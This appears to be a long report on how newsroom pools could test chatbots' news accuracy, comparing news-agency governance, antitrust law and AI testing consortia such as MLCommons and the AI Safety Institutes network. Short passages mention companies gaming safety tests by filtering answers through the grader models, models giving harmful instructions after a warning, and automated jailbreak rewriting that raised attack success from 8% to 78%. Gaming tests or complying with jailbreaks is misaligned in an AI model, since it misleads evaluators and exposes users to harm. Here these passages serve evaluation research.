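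The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how the companies that make them can comply with the AI Act. Kahn reports that the code requires developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. It calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. They match these phrases to their own three levels of access and suggest that the lowest might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. A company could therefore argue that evaluators need only question such a model and read its answers.

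None of these three arrangements appears to require anyone to check everyday chatbot answers about the news. An auditor might choose to check for election falsehoods or dangerous medical advice, but a company could probably meet all its obligations even if its chatbot kept getting basic news facts wrong, such as who the Pope is.

### Using a newsroom pool and an inside audit together

A newsroom pool could cover much of what the audits leave out, and the auditors could explain some of the pool's findings. The table compares a pool that asks some questions every day with an audit at about level 2.

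| Fault | Newsroom pool | Inside audit |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a country's laws or politics | Can find it, if a member knows the country | Would probably miss it |
| Sudden change in the answers | Can see the change but has to guess the cause | Can look for the cause in company records |
| Fault that lasts five days | Can notice it, if a daily question happens to touch on it | Could miss it without continuous monitoring |
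| Fault in a version made for one customer | Would miss it | Can find it, if the version is in scope |
| Weak protection of users' conversations | Would miss it | Can find basic failures |
| Fault that neither group thought to test for | Would probably miss it | Might hear of it from staff |

The pool could give the auditors its saved answers, with the time, place and type of account for each. The auditors could then search the company's logs to estimate how many other people had received similar answers, and check whether the company already knew about the fault. Because the logs contain private conversations, the auditors would have to publish totals and keep the conversations confidential.

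In return, the auditors could help the pool separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the world. Suppose a chatbot fails 40% of the anchor questions in June and 33% in September, after an update. In September the auditors also put the same questions to the June version, with its old instructions and settings but a live web search, and it fails 36%. Four of the seven points of improvement then come from changes in the news or on the web, and three from the company's update. Measuring differences this small reliably would take many answers. The company would also have to keep the old model, along with its hidden instructions and search settings.

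It is hard for journalists to do inside audits themselves, because auditors usually have to keep most of what they see secret and a journalist's job is to publish. A reporter who read a company's incident records under a confidentiality agreement might be unable to use the same facts even if another source offered them.

The newsrooms would therefore do better to stay outside and agree in advance on a few facts that the auditors are allowed to pass on. These could include the dates of major changes, roughly how many people received a faulty answer, and whether the test accounts got the same version as everyone else. The company would have to consent, since no current rule appears to entitle a newsroom pool to this information. The six companies due to hire auditors by the end of December could write such a list into the contracts.

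## Who owns and controls a news pool

Newsrooms that test chatbots together from outside still have to decide who picks the questions, who can join, and who can withhold an awkward result. News organisations have settled these questions under four different structures. The Associated Press (AP) belongs to newspapers that use its reports, Reuters belongs to a company with shareholders, Agence France-Presse (AFP) has no owner, and the EBU is an association of broadcasters.

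| | AP | Reuters | AFP | EBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | US newspaper members elect the board | Shareholders elect the parent company's board | Directors from the press, broadcasting, the state, the staff and outside | Member broadcasters, in a General Assembly |
| Who picks the editor | The chief executive, whom the board hires | The company's management | The chief executive, whom the board elects | Each member has its own editor |
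| Who can be refused | An applicant for membership, but not for being a member's rival | Nobody applies, because outlets are customers | Nobody applies, because outlets are customers | A broadcaster that does not meet the membership criteria |
| Main check on the strongest party | The elected board and a court decree | Trustees with a special share | A law that protects the chief executive from dismissal | The other members' votes |

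### AP: newspapers as owners and suppliers

New York newspapers founded AP in 1846 to get news from the war with Mexico. AP is a non-profit cooperative, and according to AP's *Our people*, its American newspaper members elect the board. Senior managers run the agency day to day. A member can vote against directors who let the service get worse, but it has no vote on individual stories. A foreign broadcaster can buy the same reports without a vote.

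Members have also supplied much of the news. Under the by-laws described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), each newspaper had to send AP all the "spontaneous" news of its district promptly, such as a factory fire, but could keep stories that came from its own enterprise. It also had to print some AP news regularly. The directors could fine a member $1,000 or suspend it for breaking the rules, and the other members could expel it.

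A testing pool could copy the rule that members must contribute. If every newsroom had to grade 100 answers per round or lose its early access to the results, members could not free ride on each other, although outsiders could still use the results without contributing. The exception for a newspaper's own stories is also worth copying, because newsrooms would have less reason to try new tests if they had to share every test they ran.

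AP's members owned it together but had unequal power. In board elections they had an extra vote for every $25 of AP bonds they held, so a newspaper with $1,000 in bonds had 41 votes, compared with one for a newspaper without bonds. In 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members held $1,000 or more each, and together they held over half of all the bonds. A lower court found that the bondholders' votes decided who became a director. The directors divided the agency's costs among the members, who could not appeal.

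A pool that allocated votes by how much each member pays could end up the same way, with two or three large broadcasters choosing the people who choose the questions. The pool could avoid this by giving larger payers more votes on the budget but every member one vote on the test itself.

### Reuters: a commercial owner with trustees

Reuters is part of Thomson Reuters, and a holding company of the Thomson family owns most of the shares. The outlets that use Reuters have no vote. Their protection is the Trust Principles, which date from 1941 and commit Reuters to independence, integrity and freedom from bias. The merged company adopted the principles when Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, according to The Baron's *Lord Mark Malloch-Brown becomes Trust Principles trustee* (2011).

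A separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, guards the principles. It holds a single special share that lets it outvote an unwelcome buyer who acquires a large stake. Its directors act as trustees. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, there are between 14 and 18 of them, and they meet at least twice a year. A nomination committee proposes new trustees and the Founders Share Company's own board appoints them, so the Thomson family does not choose them directly. The trustees can speak to the parent company's board and to Reuters' editor-in-chief, but they do not run the newsroom.

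The special share protects Reuters better against a new buyer than against its existing owner. Under one of its principles, Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, yet the trustees accepted the Thomson family's majority. At least one trustee has also had links to the family. The Baron's *Trust Principles guardians add two new directors* (2016) notes that one of the two, Ronald Close, had served on the board of *The Globe and Mail*, the family's newspaper in Toronto. This doesn't show that Close favoured the family, but a testing pool with trustees would need a rule about such links.

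Trustees could suit a pool that depends on one large funder, because the editor could appeal to them if the funder wanted a result softened. But trustees who meet twice a year cannot settle a dispute about results due within days, so they would need the power to decide urgent cases between meetings.

### AFP: an agency without shares

AFP descends from Havas, a commercial agency that began in 1835. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, AFP became a public body in September 1944, and a law of January 1957 made it autonomous. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 347*, a minister explains that AFP operates on commercial lines but has no share capital, and therefore no shareholders' meeting to supervise its board.

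Nobody can buy AFP. The state is the more obvious risk to its independence, because it subscribes to the service, pays AFP for work in the public interest and names some of the directors. The 1957 law therefore forbids AFP to be controlled by any political, ideological or economic group, and makes its chief executive hard to dismiss.

The original board had 15 members besides the chief executive: eight from French newspapers, three from the state, two from public broadcasting and two from the staff. Removing the chief executive took at least 12 votes, with the chief executive absent, according to the older text quoted in a French Sénat report. The newspapers and the state together had only 11. If the board rejected a proposal to remove the chief executive, or if fewer than 12 directors attended each of two meetings held a fortnight apart, any three directors could take the matter to a separate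 higher council.

In a 2014 report, the Inspection générale des finances, the finance ministry's inspectorate, ruled out changing the guarantees of independence but proposed changes to the board and a longer term for the chief executive. A 2015 reform cut the newspapers' seats to five and added five outside directors, while the state kept its three seats.

Politicians may seek seats on the higher council, which is meant to protect AFP's independence. In practice, a former prefect and a former ambassador used to hold two of the seats. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed giving those seats to two members of parliament, partly so that parliament would have a say in choosing AFP's outside directors.

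AFP also has a commercial reason to keep its distance from the government. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a defender of the 1957 law argued that AFP would lose its customers the day it was labelled a state agency. Foreign newspapers can cancel their subscriptions if they stop trusting AFP. A testing pool that gives its results away has no subscriptions to lose, so if it took public money, it would need stronger formal protection than AFP has.

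AFP's rule on dismissal would be easy to adapt. If a pool with 15 directors needed 12 votes to remove the editor of the test, any four directors could protect an editor who published something unpopular. They could also protect an incompetent editor, so the pool would need an outside body to hear appeals, as AFP has.

### The EBU: an association of broadcasters

The EBU is a non-profit association under Swiss law. EBU's *Governance* describes a General Assembly of members that meets twice a year, sets strategy and approves the finances. The assembly also elects an Executive Board of 11 people from member organisations for two-year terms, so no member can fill the board with its own people without the consent of the others. The board meets about seven times a year, and its chair for 2025 and 2026 comes from France Télévisions.

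Membership of the EBU is open to authorised broadcasters from the European Broadcasting Area, which a United Nations agency defines, or from other Council of Europe countries. The EBU says they must offer varied and balanced programmes for all sections of the population. A group of senior lawyers examines each application and advises the board (EBU, *Statutes Group*, 2026). Applying written criteria makes it harder for a member to keep out a broadcaster simply because it is a rival.

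The EBU has no editor-in-chief over its members, which protects each newsroom from the others but leaves the association exposed to members controlled by their governments. Three Russian broadcasters belonged to the EBU until 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the board suspended their representatives from its governance groups, according to CEETV's *EBU suspends Russian members* (2022). By then the three had already said they intended to leave because the EBU had excluded Russia from the Eurovision Song Contest.

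This problem could be worse in a testing pool, because a state-controlled member might mark answers about its own government. The pool could require a newsroom from another country to mark those answers too. It would also need a way to suspend a member without waiting for the next yearly meeting, as the EBU's board did.

Large associations can make divisive decisions, but the losing side may not accept them. In December 2025 the EBU's members voted by secret ballot on new Eurovision rules, during a dispute over Israel's place in the contest. ESCToday's *EBU's statement regarding the General Assembly's outcome* reports that a large majority saw no need for a further vote on who could take part. Several broadcasters then withdrew from the 2026 contest. If members left a testing pool, it would lose coverage of their languages, and its results would no longer be continuous.

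### How AP's members kept their rivals out

For decades AP's members could decide whether a competing newspaper got AP's news. When AP was an Illinois corporation, a member could veto a rival's application. The Supreme Court of Illinois found that AP was restraining trade, so AP reorganised in New York in 1900 and replaced the veto with a "right of protest". It took four fifths of all the members to overrule a protest.

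AP softened the rule in 1942, while the Department of Justice was investigating the agency. A simple majority could now admit a newspaper over its rival's objection. But the newcomer had to pay 10% of everything AP had collected since 1900 from members in the same field (morning or evening papers in the same city). For a morning paper in New York, this came to $1,432,142.73. The newcomer also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and share those services with its rivals if they asked. If an applicant had no rival among the members, the board could admit it free of charge.

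A newspaper outside AP could not buy news from individual members either, because AP's by-laws forbade them to sell it. The ban covered 1,179 of the 1,803 English-language dailies in the United States, with 83% of total circulation.

The government sued under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade, and the Supreme Court ruled against AP in June 1945. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, addressed AP's defences one by one.

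AP pointed out that other agencies existed and that some newspapers managed without its service. Black replied that an agreement could be illegal without creating a complete monopoly, and that AP's news did not have to be indispensable as long as a newspaper without it would probably be at a disadvantage. The lower court had found that no newspaper could afford to collect the world's news alone, so exclusion from the largest shared service was a serious handicap.

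AP also argued that owners can choose their associates and decide whom to sell to. Black accepted that a single owner generally can, but more than 1,200 publishers had combined their power and used it against their competitors. AP's being a cooperative didn't change his conclusion, and good motives wouldn't have changed it either.

AP's last defence was freedom of the press. Black thought this counted against AP, because the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public benefits from many opposing sources of news. "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some," he wrote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a contest between two ideas of press freedom, one centred on the rights of dominant newspapers and the other on those of readers and smaller papers.

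### What the ruling still allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's decree in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al*, which the Supreme Court upheld, let AP restrict admission on two conditions. Members in the same city and field as the applicant could have no power to set or waive the terms of admission, and AP had to state in its by-laws that it would not consider how a new member would affect competition with existing ones.

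The courts objected to AP's rule of keeping its news for members because AP also had barriers to joining. They did not find the rule illegal in itself, and suspended it only until AP removed those barriers. A shared service could therefore be exclusive if its members' rivals had a fair chance to join.

Later courts have not extended the ruling to every association that refuses applicants. In 2022 a federal appeal court ruled against Kjersti Flaa, a journalist who had sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association after it refused her membership. According to Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States, 326 U.S. 1 (1945)*, the court distinguished her case from AP's because AP was a large organisation that explicitly excluded competitors and forbade its members to deal with outsiders.

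In July 2019 the Department of Justice proposed ending the AP decree, according to MLex's *DOJ proposes terminating 1944 decree with The Associated Press* (2019). In May 2025 the department's *Judgment Termination Initiative* still listed no motion to end it. The Supreme Court's ruling would remain a precedent even if the decree ended.

### Membership and results in a testing pool

A testing pool is unlikely to matter as much to a newspaper's survival as AP's wire did in 1945, because a newsroom can report well on politics without knowing Gemini's error rate. But the results could become valuable if members used them to choose AI tools, negotiate with AI companies or publish exclusive stories, and then the AP case would be a useful guide.

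Suppose a pool has one member in Dublin, and a second Dublin newspaper applies. The pool could probably reject the newspaper legally if it failed a marking test that every applicant takes. A rejection would be much harder to defend if the existing member could block the application, or if the pool was protecting that member's exclusive stories. American law might not govern a pool based in Europe, but European competition law also restricts agreements between competitors.

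A pool should also use the same formula to set every newcomer's entry fee. For example, if ten founders had spent €440,000 on a bank of questions, an eleventh member would pay €40,000, an equal share of the cost. Only newspapers that competed with an existing member had to pay AP's 1942 fee, even though it too looked like a contribution to past costs.

The pool could also give its members the detailed results a few weeks early, as long as others could join on fair terms. Forbidding members to run their own tests or share them with outsiders would be riskier, since this would resemble AP's ban on selling news to non-members. Keeping questions secret until the pool retires them is easier to justify.

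Each member should also decide for itself how to respond to a bad score. If 22 broadcasters publish a finding that one chatbot invents quotations, each can stop using it or refuse to license articles to its maker. If they agree with each other to do so, they are organising a boycott, and the company could sue them even if the finding was correct.

### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI already face an antitrust case over cooperation on safety. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued them in a federal court in California. The four want to represent all such subscribers in the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

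The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the development of AI, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own. The allegations are unproven, and the plaintiffs may find it hard to show that replies on social media amounted to an agreement.

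Amodei had expected the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

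Many lawyers think existing antitrust law leaves room for joint safety work. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

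A pool of newsrooms is in a much safer position than the companies in this case, whose alleged pact would limit what they themselves sell. The newsrooms do not sell the chatbots they test, and their results help customers compare rival products. If Perplexity scores better than Gemini on sourcing, publishing the result should increase competition between them.

The risk grows if AI companies join and make promises that depend on the test results. Companies that agree only on how to count false quotations can still release whatever they like. If they also agree not to release a model until it passes, they limit each other's products. They may have good reasons, but they may need a regulator to set the requirement instead.

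A pool that wanted more certainty could describe its plans to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. The department and the FTC are also rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Users and subjects

AP's voting members are newspapers that print its reports. If AP gets an election result wrong, they print the mistake and have to correct it, so they have a strong reason to elect directors who care about accuracy. But when a rival applied to join, the members' interests conflicted with their readers', and the courts had to intervene.

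Some members of a consortium that tests AI may make the chatbots being tested. An AI company may want an accurate test for its own engineers, but it also gains from a public test that is easy on its chatbot, so member control could weaken the test. For example, if Google had been able to vote on the rules of the broadcasters' study, it would have had a reason to oppose the strict rule on missing links, which hurt Gemini's score.

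Adding rival companies does not solve this. OpenAI might support a rule that hurts Gemini, but all the companies would benefit from easier questions, fewer rounds or a long delay before publication. A majority of AI companies could vote for all three without breaking any rules.

The AI companies know things that outside testers cannot see, so a pool could still let them comment on the draft rules and give them ten days to point out factual mistakes in the marks. It would print their replies beside the results. Only the newsrooms would vote on the questions, the marking, publication and who holds the editor's job.

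## How AI testing consortia are organised

MLCommons, a consortium that grades chatbots on safety, collects dues from AI companies and gives them a vote. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, by contrast, is made up of government institutes and offices. Two other bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium run by the American government, mostly write guidance. None of the four regularly tests chatbots on the news, but a pool of newsrooms could copy some of their rules on membership, secret test questions and publication.

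### MLCommons and its members

MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 125 members, grew out of a project begun in 2018 to measure how fast computers run AI programs. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of MLCommons' safety test for chatbots.

According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, companies with at least 500 full-time employees paid $90,000 to join and $90,000 a year, and got a vote. Smaller companies also got a vote, but paid $18,000 to join and $18,000 a year. Academics could vote without paying. Non-profit and government bodies paid as much as companies of their size but had no vote. A large public service broadcaster would therefore have paid $180,000 in its first year and had no vote, while a commercial newspaper with 400 staff could have had a vote for $36,000. MLCommons planned to raise these fees from June 2025.

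The working group that designs the AILuminate test is open to non-members and makes decisions by consensus. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta's research laboratory, NewsGuard and AVERI, among others. Of the three chairs credited in the 2025 paper, one worked at Google and two at universities. Consensus stops the companies from outvoting everyone else, but it may let a company delay a rule it dislikes.

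### How AILuminate tests and grades a chatbot

AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unsafe advice about elections. It does not measure how accurate or useful a chatbot's answers are, so a chatbot that refused every request could get the top grade, although MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls such a system an outlier.

Each language has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 per hazard, and another 12,000 public ones for practice. Each prompt is a single question with no follow-up. Contractors write most of them, but for Hindi MLCommons also commissioned an Indian group, Tattle Civic Tech, because the usual suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. Tattle wrote 1,000 prompts for each of two hazards with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists.

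MLCommons tests a complete chatbot with fixed settings, including its hidden instructions and filters. If the company changes any of these, MLCommons treats it as a different system. Under this rule, every new set of instructions for Grok would have needed its own test. But MLCommons reached some chatbots through their programming interfaces, so their grades may not apply to the apps most people use.

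The grade depends on how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with a reference:

relative ratio = chatbot's unsafe share / reference's unsafe share

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest small models that anyone can download and using the worse score. A chatbot earns "Good" if its share of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference. Lower ratios earn "Very Good", while higher ones earn "Fair" or, from 3 upwards, "Poor". To earn "Excellent", a chatbot can give unsafe answers no more than 0.1% of the time, which is 12 answers in 12,000.

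Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and a chatbot to 1.2%. The ratio is 0.6, so the chatbot gets "Good". If better small models later lower the reference's rate to 0.7%, the ratio becomes 1.7 and the same chatbot gets "Fair". MLCommons expects the reference to improve, which would gradually raise the standard. But to tell whether the chatbot itself has changed, readers need the percentages as well as the grades.

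Several AI models mark the answers together, and MLCommons keeps their identities secret. Otherwise a company could use the same models to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. The developers tuned the marking models to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so the models wrongly fail many safe ones. Since the reference has the same bias, some of the error cancels out, but the remaining uncertainty can still span more than one grade.

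Testing with a fixed list of prompts also understates what a determined user can do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that rewrote its prompts after each attempt. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

### Who may publish AILuminate results

Only MLCommons may release AILuminate results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the practice prompts, so a newspaper that ran them on ChatGPT would break the rules by reporting what it found. The guidelines also forbid comparing an AILuminate grade with the result of another test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, companies can use the practice test internally and apply for the official test when they think they are ready.

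MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first release because the public was most interested in them. Companies that sponsored the project could also ask to be included. MLCommons publishes grades for named systems. But for tests still in development, such as its draft on jailbreaks (attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards), it uses only downloadable models and removes their names.

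A company cannot see which hidden prompts its chatbot failed, which protects the prompts but makes it hard to challenge a result. When MLCommons tests a chatbot online, it still has to send the prompts to a server that the company may control, so it also relies on rules. It prohibits companies from selectively training a chatbot to avoid the tested subjects, and from advertising a grade for a version whose instructions differ from those tested. Companies that break these rules can be permanently banned.

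The threat of a ban from the test works only on companies that want a grade to show customers. A company that did badly would probably be glad to be left out of the next round, so newsrooms would have less power over it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lets each developer arrange its own outside assessments and proposes no common test. It also leaves out general performance tests, which would include tests of accuracy on the news.

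The Forum reasons that the right assessment depends on the risk. If a model is far from being able to help someone build a weapon, an outside check of the developer's own tests may be enough. A model close to that level may also need assessors who use their own methods. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, but it gives the public no way to compare two companies. The Forum accepts that results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards.

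Repeating a developer's test is also difficult because assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking rules. The company may consider some of these secret.

### NIST's consortium and its blind tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its work to include innovation and adoption. It now also promotes the use of American AI, which could be awkward if a joint test found American chatbots unreliable.

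Organisations with relevant technical skills can apply to join NIST's AI consortium, and NIST admits them on a first-come, first-served basis. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and work in six task groups. One drafts standards and passes them to private standards bodies, and another designs forms for documenting AI systems. The group most relevant to news works with IARPA, an intelligence research agency, on misinformation and faulty reasoning, but its work is meant to help intelligence analysts.

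NIST began a separate testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models for tests on data they have never seen. The first tests are in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and cover models that interpret pictures as well as text. NIST plans to add language tasks later, and warns that early results from so few datasets will not predict how well a model does elsewhere.

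AITE also invites outsiders to contribute data. In return, NIST tests leading models on the data and gives the contributor a comparison of the models. Once NIST accepts language tasks, a pool of newsrooms could supply unpublished questions for NIST to run. But NIST tests models through a programming interface, and questions about the news would be out of date if NIST didn't run them for months.

### A joint test in ten languages

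The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 and ran its first joint exercise that month. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a "proof-of-concept" led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

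*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which every member except the United States took part. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether an AI judge could replace human markers. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

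The institutes put together 699 English prompts from existing tests. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48 came from a Japanese collection on private and sensitive information, and 251 came from a Meta test of jailbreaks. The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

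Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages and sent out the answers with a marking guide. Each participating institute marked the answers in one to three languages. The markers decided whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. An AI judge also marked the answers, but a human's mark overruled it.

The markers accepted more than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but the results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Both models did best at protecting intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaks. The models appear only as A and B in the published results, so a buyer cannot tell which was safer.

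If 80% of answers to 699 prompts are acceptable, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, so the largest gaps between languages are unlikely to be due to chance alone. For violent crime, which had only 100 prompts, the margin is about ±8 points, and smaller differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

### Why the countries' results differed

Some of the differences came from the prompts. A translated question could still contain English names or refer to Japanese media figures, making it odd for someone in another country to ask. Vij and colleagues would prefer to rewrite prompts for each culture, but acknowledge that the new versions might not be equally difficult.

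The models also behaved differently across languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided blunt refusals, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. This could make refusals harder to recognise. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Markers then had to decide whether the whole answer was acceptable, much as NPR had to decide how to treat late caveats.

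Invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. A meaningless answer may be harmless, but it does not show that the safeguards worked, so the institutes added a "not applicable" category during marking. MLCommons had the same problem when it tested models on pictures, as some models seemed safe only because they had misinterpreted the request.

The markers were another source of disagreement. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few markers and little cross-checking. As in the broadcasters' study, a low score in one language could therefore come from stricter marking.

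Computer set-ups can also affect the answers. To check this, Japan repeated the Japanese test and Australia repeated the Mandarin test, with the same settings but slightly different set-ups. The institutes also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis.

The models' weak resistance to jailbreaks may partly result from the test's design. Vij and colleagues put the system's instructions and the user's text into one message. A deployed chatbot normally receives the two separately, which can help it give priority to the company's instructions.

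### The third exercise and the division of labour

In July 2025 the network published results from a third exercise, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that test results were not the main purpose, and they do not name the two models in Singapore's part.

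That part had 158 tasks in nine languages. The tools were imitations, so an agent could try to send a stolen password without doing harm. Two AI judges marked the agents' work this time, and the human markers could see the judges' verdicts. Some markers may have followed the judges on difficult cases, which would make humans and judges seem to agree more than they did.

The institutes shared the work unevenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared each institute's role in all three exercises and found that those leading the exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from marking answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, including ten on fraud, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European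 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues class its role as running tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test does not give a member control over the test's methods, publication or future. Letting one member run everything makes the results more consistent, but testing may stop if that member leaves. In the EBU study, all 22 broadcasters put the questions to the chatbots themselves. This needed little more than a web browser, so any of them could have carried on in its own language if the central team had stopped work.

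### The consortia compared

The table compares these arrangements with those of the EBU study and AP. "Not stated" marks details missing from the organisation's published description or, for AITE, from the press report.

| | Who belongs | Do tested companies vote? | Who pays | What it tests | How often | Are companies named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Companies, academics, non-profits, public bodies | Yes, if they are paying members | Members and sponsors | Whole chatbots with fixed settings | By version or on request | Yes, in official results |
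| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Not stated, but the members are developers | Not stated | No joint test; each developer arranges its own | No schedule | No joint results |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations with technical skills | Not stated | Not stated | Develops methods and draft standards | No schedule | No joint results |
| NIST's AITE | Volunteer developers and data providers | Not stated; NIST runs it | Not stated | Models, on hidden data | Four phases from summer 2026 | Not stated |
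| International Network | Ten government members | No | Not stated; members supply staff | Mostly models, and agents built for the test | Three exercises, the last in July 2025 | Two models named, but not their scores |
| EBU study | 22 public service broadcasters | No | The broadcasters, mainly in staff time | Deployed chatbots | Once, after a smaller BBC test | Yes |
| AP | American newspapers | Not applicable; users of the news vote | Members and customers | Nothing; it supplies news | Continuous service | Not applicable |

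### The consortium proposed in 2023

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious body in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, before most of these arrangements existed. Developers and independent evaluators would join one organisation, which would coordinate tests for risks to whole societies. The researchers thought there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators had trouble sharing what they knew, and that competition could lower standards. Of the six outside evaluators they listed in September 2023, only Scale AI included factual accuracy among its subjects.

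A central body would also simplify communication. For example, if five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators each dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, they would need 140 relationships (5 × 6 + 5 × 10 + 6 × 10). If they all communicated through a consortium, they would need 21.

Other organisations have since built parts of this plan. MLCommons brings developers and independent groups together to write a shared test. The International Network lets governments compare methods, and its members have agreed on a first guide to good practice. The Frontier Model Forum describes what developers do, and NIST's consortium drafts standards.

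None of these bodies decides which evaluations matter most for the industry as a whole and delegates them to accredited evaluators, a role that Gruetzemacher and colleagues discussed for the consortium. The coordinated response they wanted when a test reveals a serious risk is also still missing. If that response meant developers agreeing to hold back a model, it could now raise the antitrust objections that Anthropic and OpenAI face in court.

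### How close they come to continuous testing

AILuminate comes closest to continuous testing of deployed chatbots. It tests the chatbot as a whole, keeps its main questions secret and publishes results for named systems. But it has no fixed schedule and does not check facts. It could easily have missed the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, because flattery is not one of the 12 hazards it tests for. Under its rules, any earlier grade would have stopped applying as soon as OpenAI changed the chatbot.

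MLCommons has good reasons for working this way. A grade is easier to interpret if it applies to one fixed system, and frequent online testing would give companies more chances to record the hidden prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also considered real conversations almost impossible to use because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts.

The International Network wants to improve testing methods, so it doesn't need to cover the latest products. Downloadable models suit this purpose because institutes in different countries can run the same version and no company can change it during testing. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but have not agreed on how to do it.

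UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice that the network's institutes have since published on this and related problems. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test conditions and a mixture of fixed rules, AI judges and human markers. France's institute suggests first asking what decision a test will inform, then running a quick version to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, apart from details that would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or break a model's safeguards.

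Some of these reasons do not apply to news. If a chatbot changes halfway through a newsroom test, the change is itself worth reporting. Most news questions are also safe to publish once the pool has retired them.

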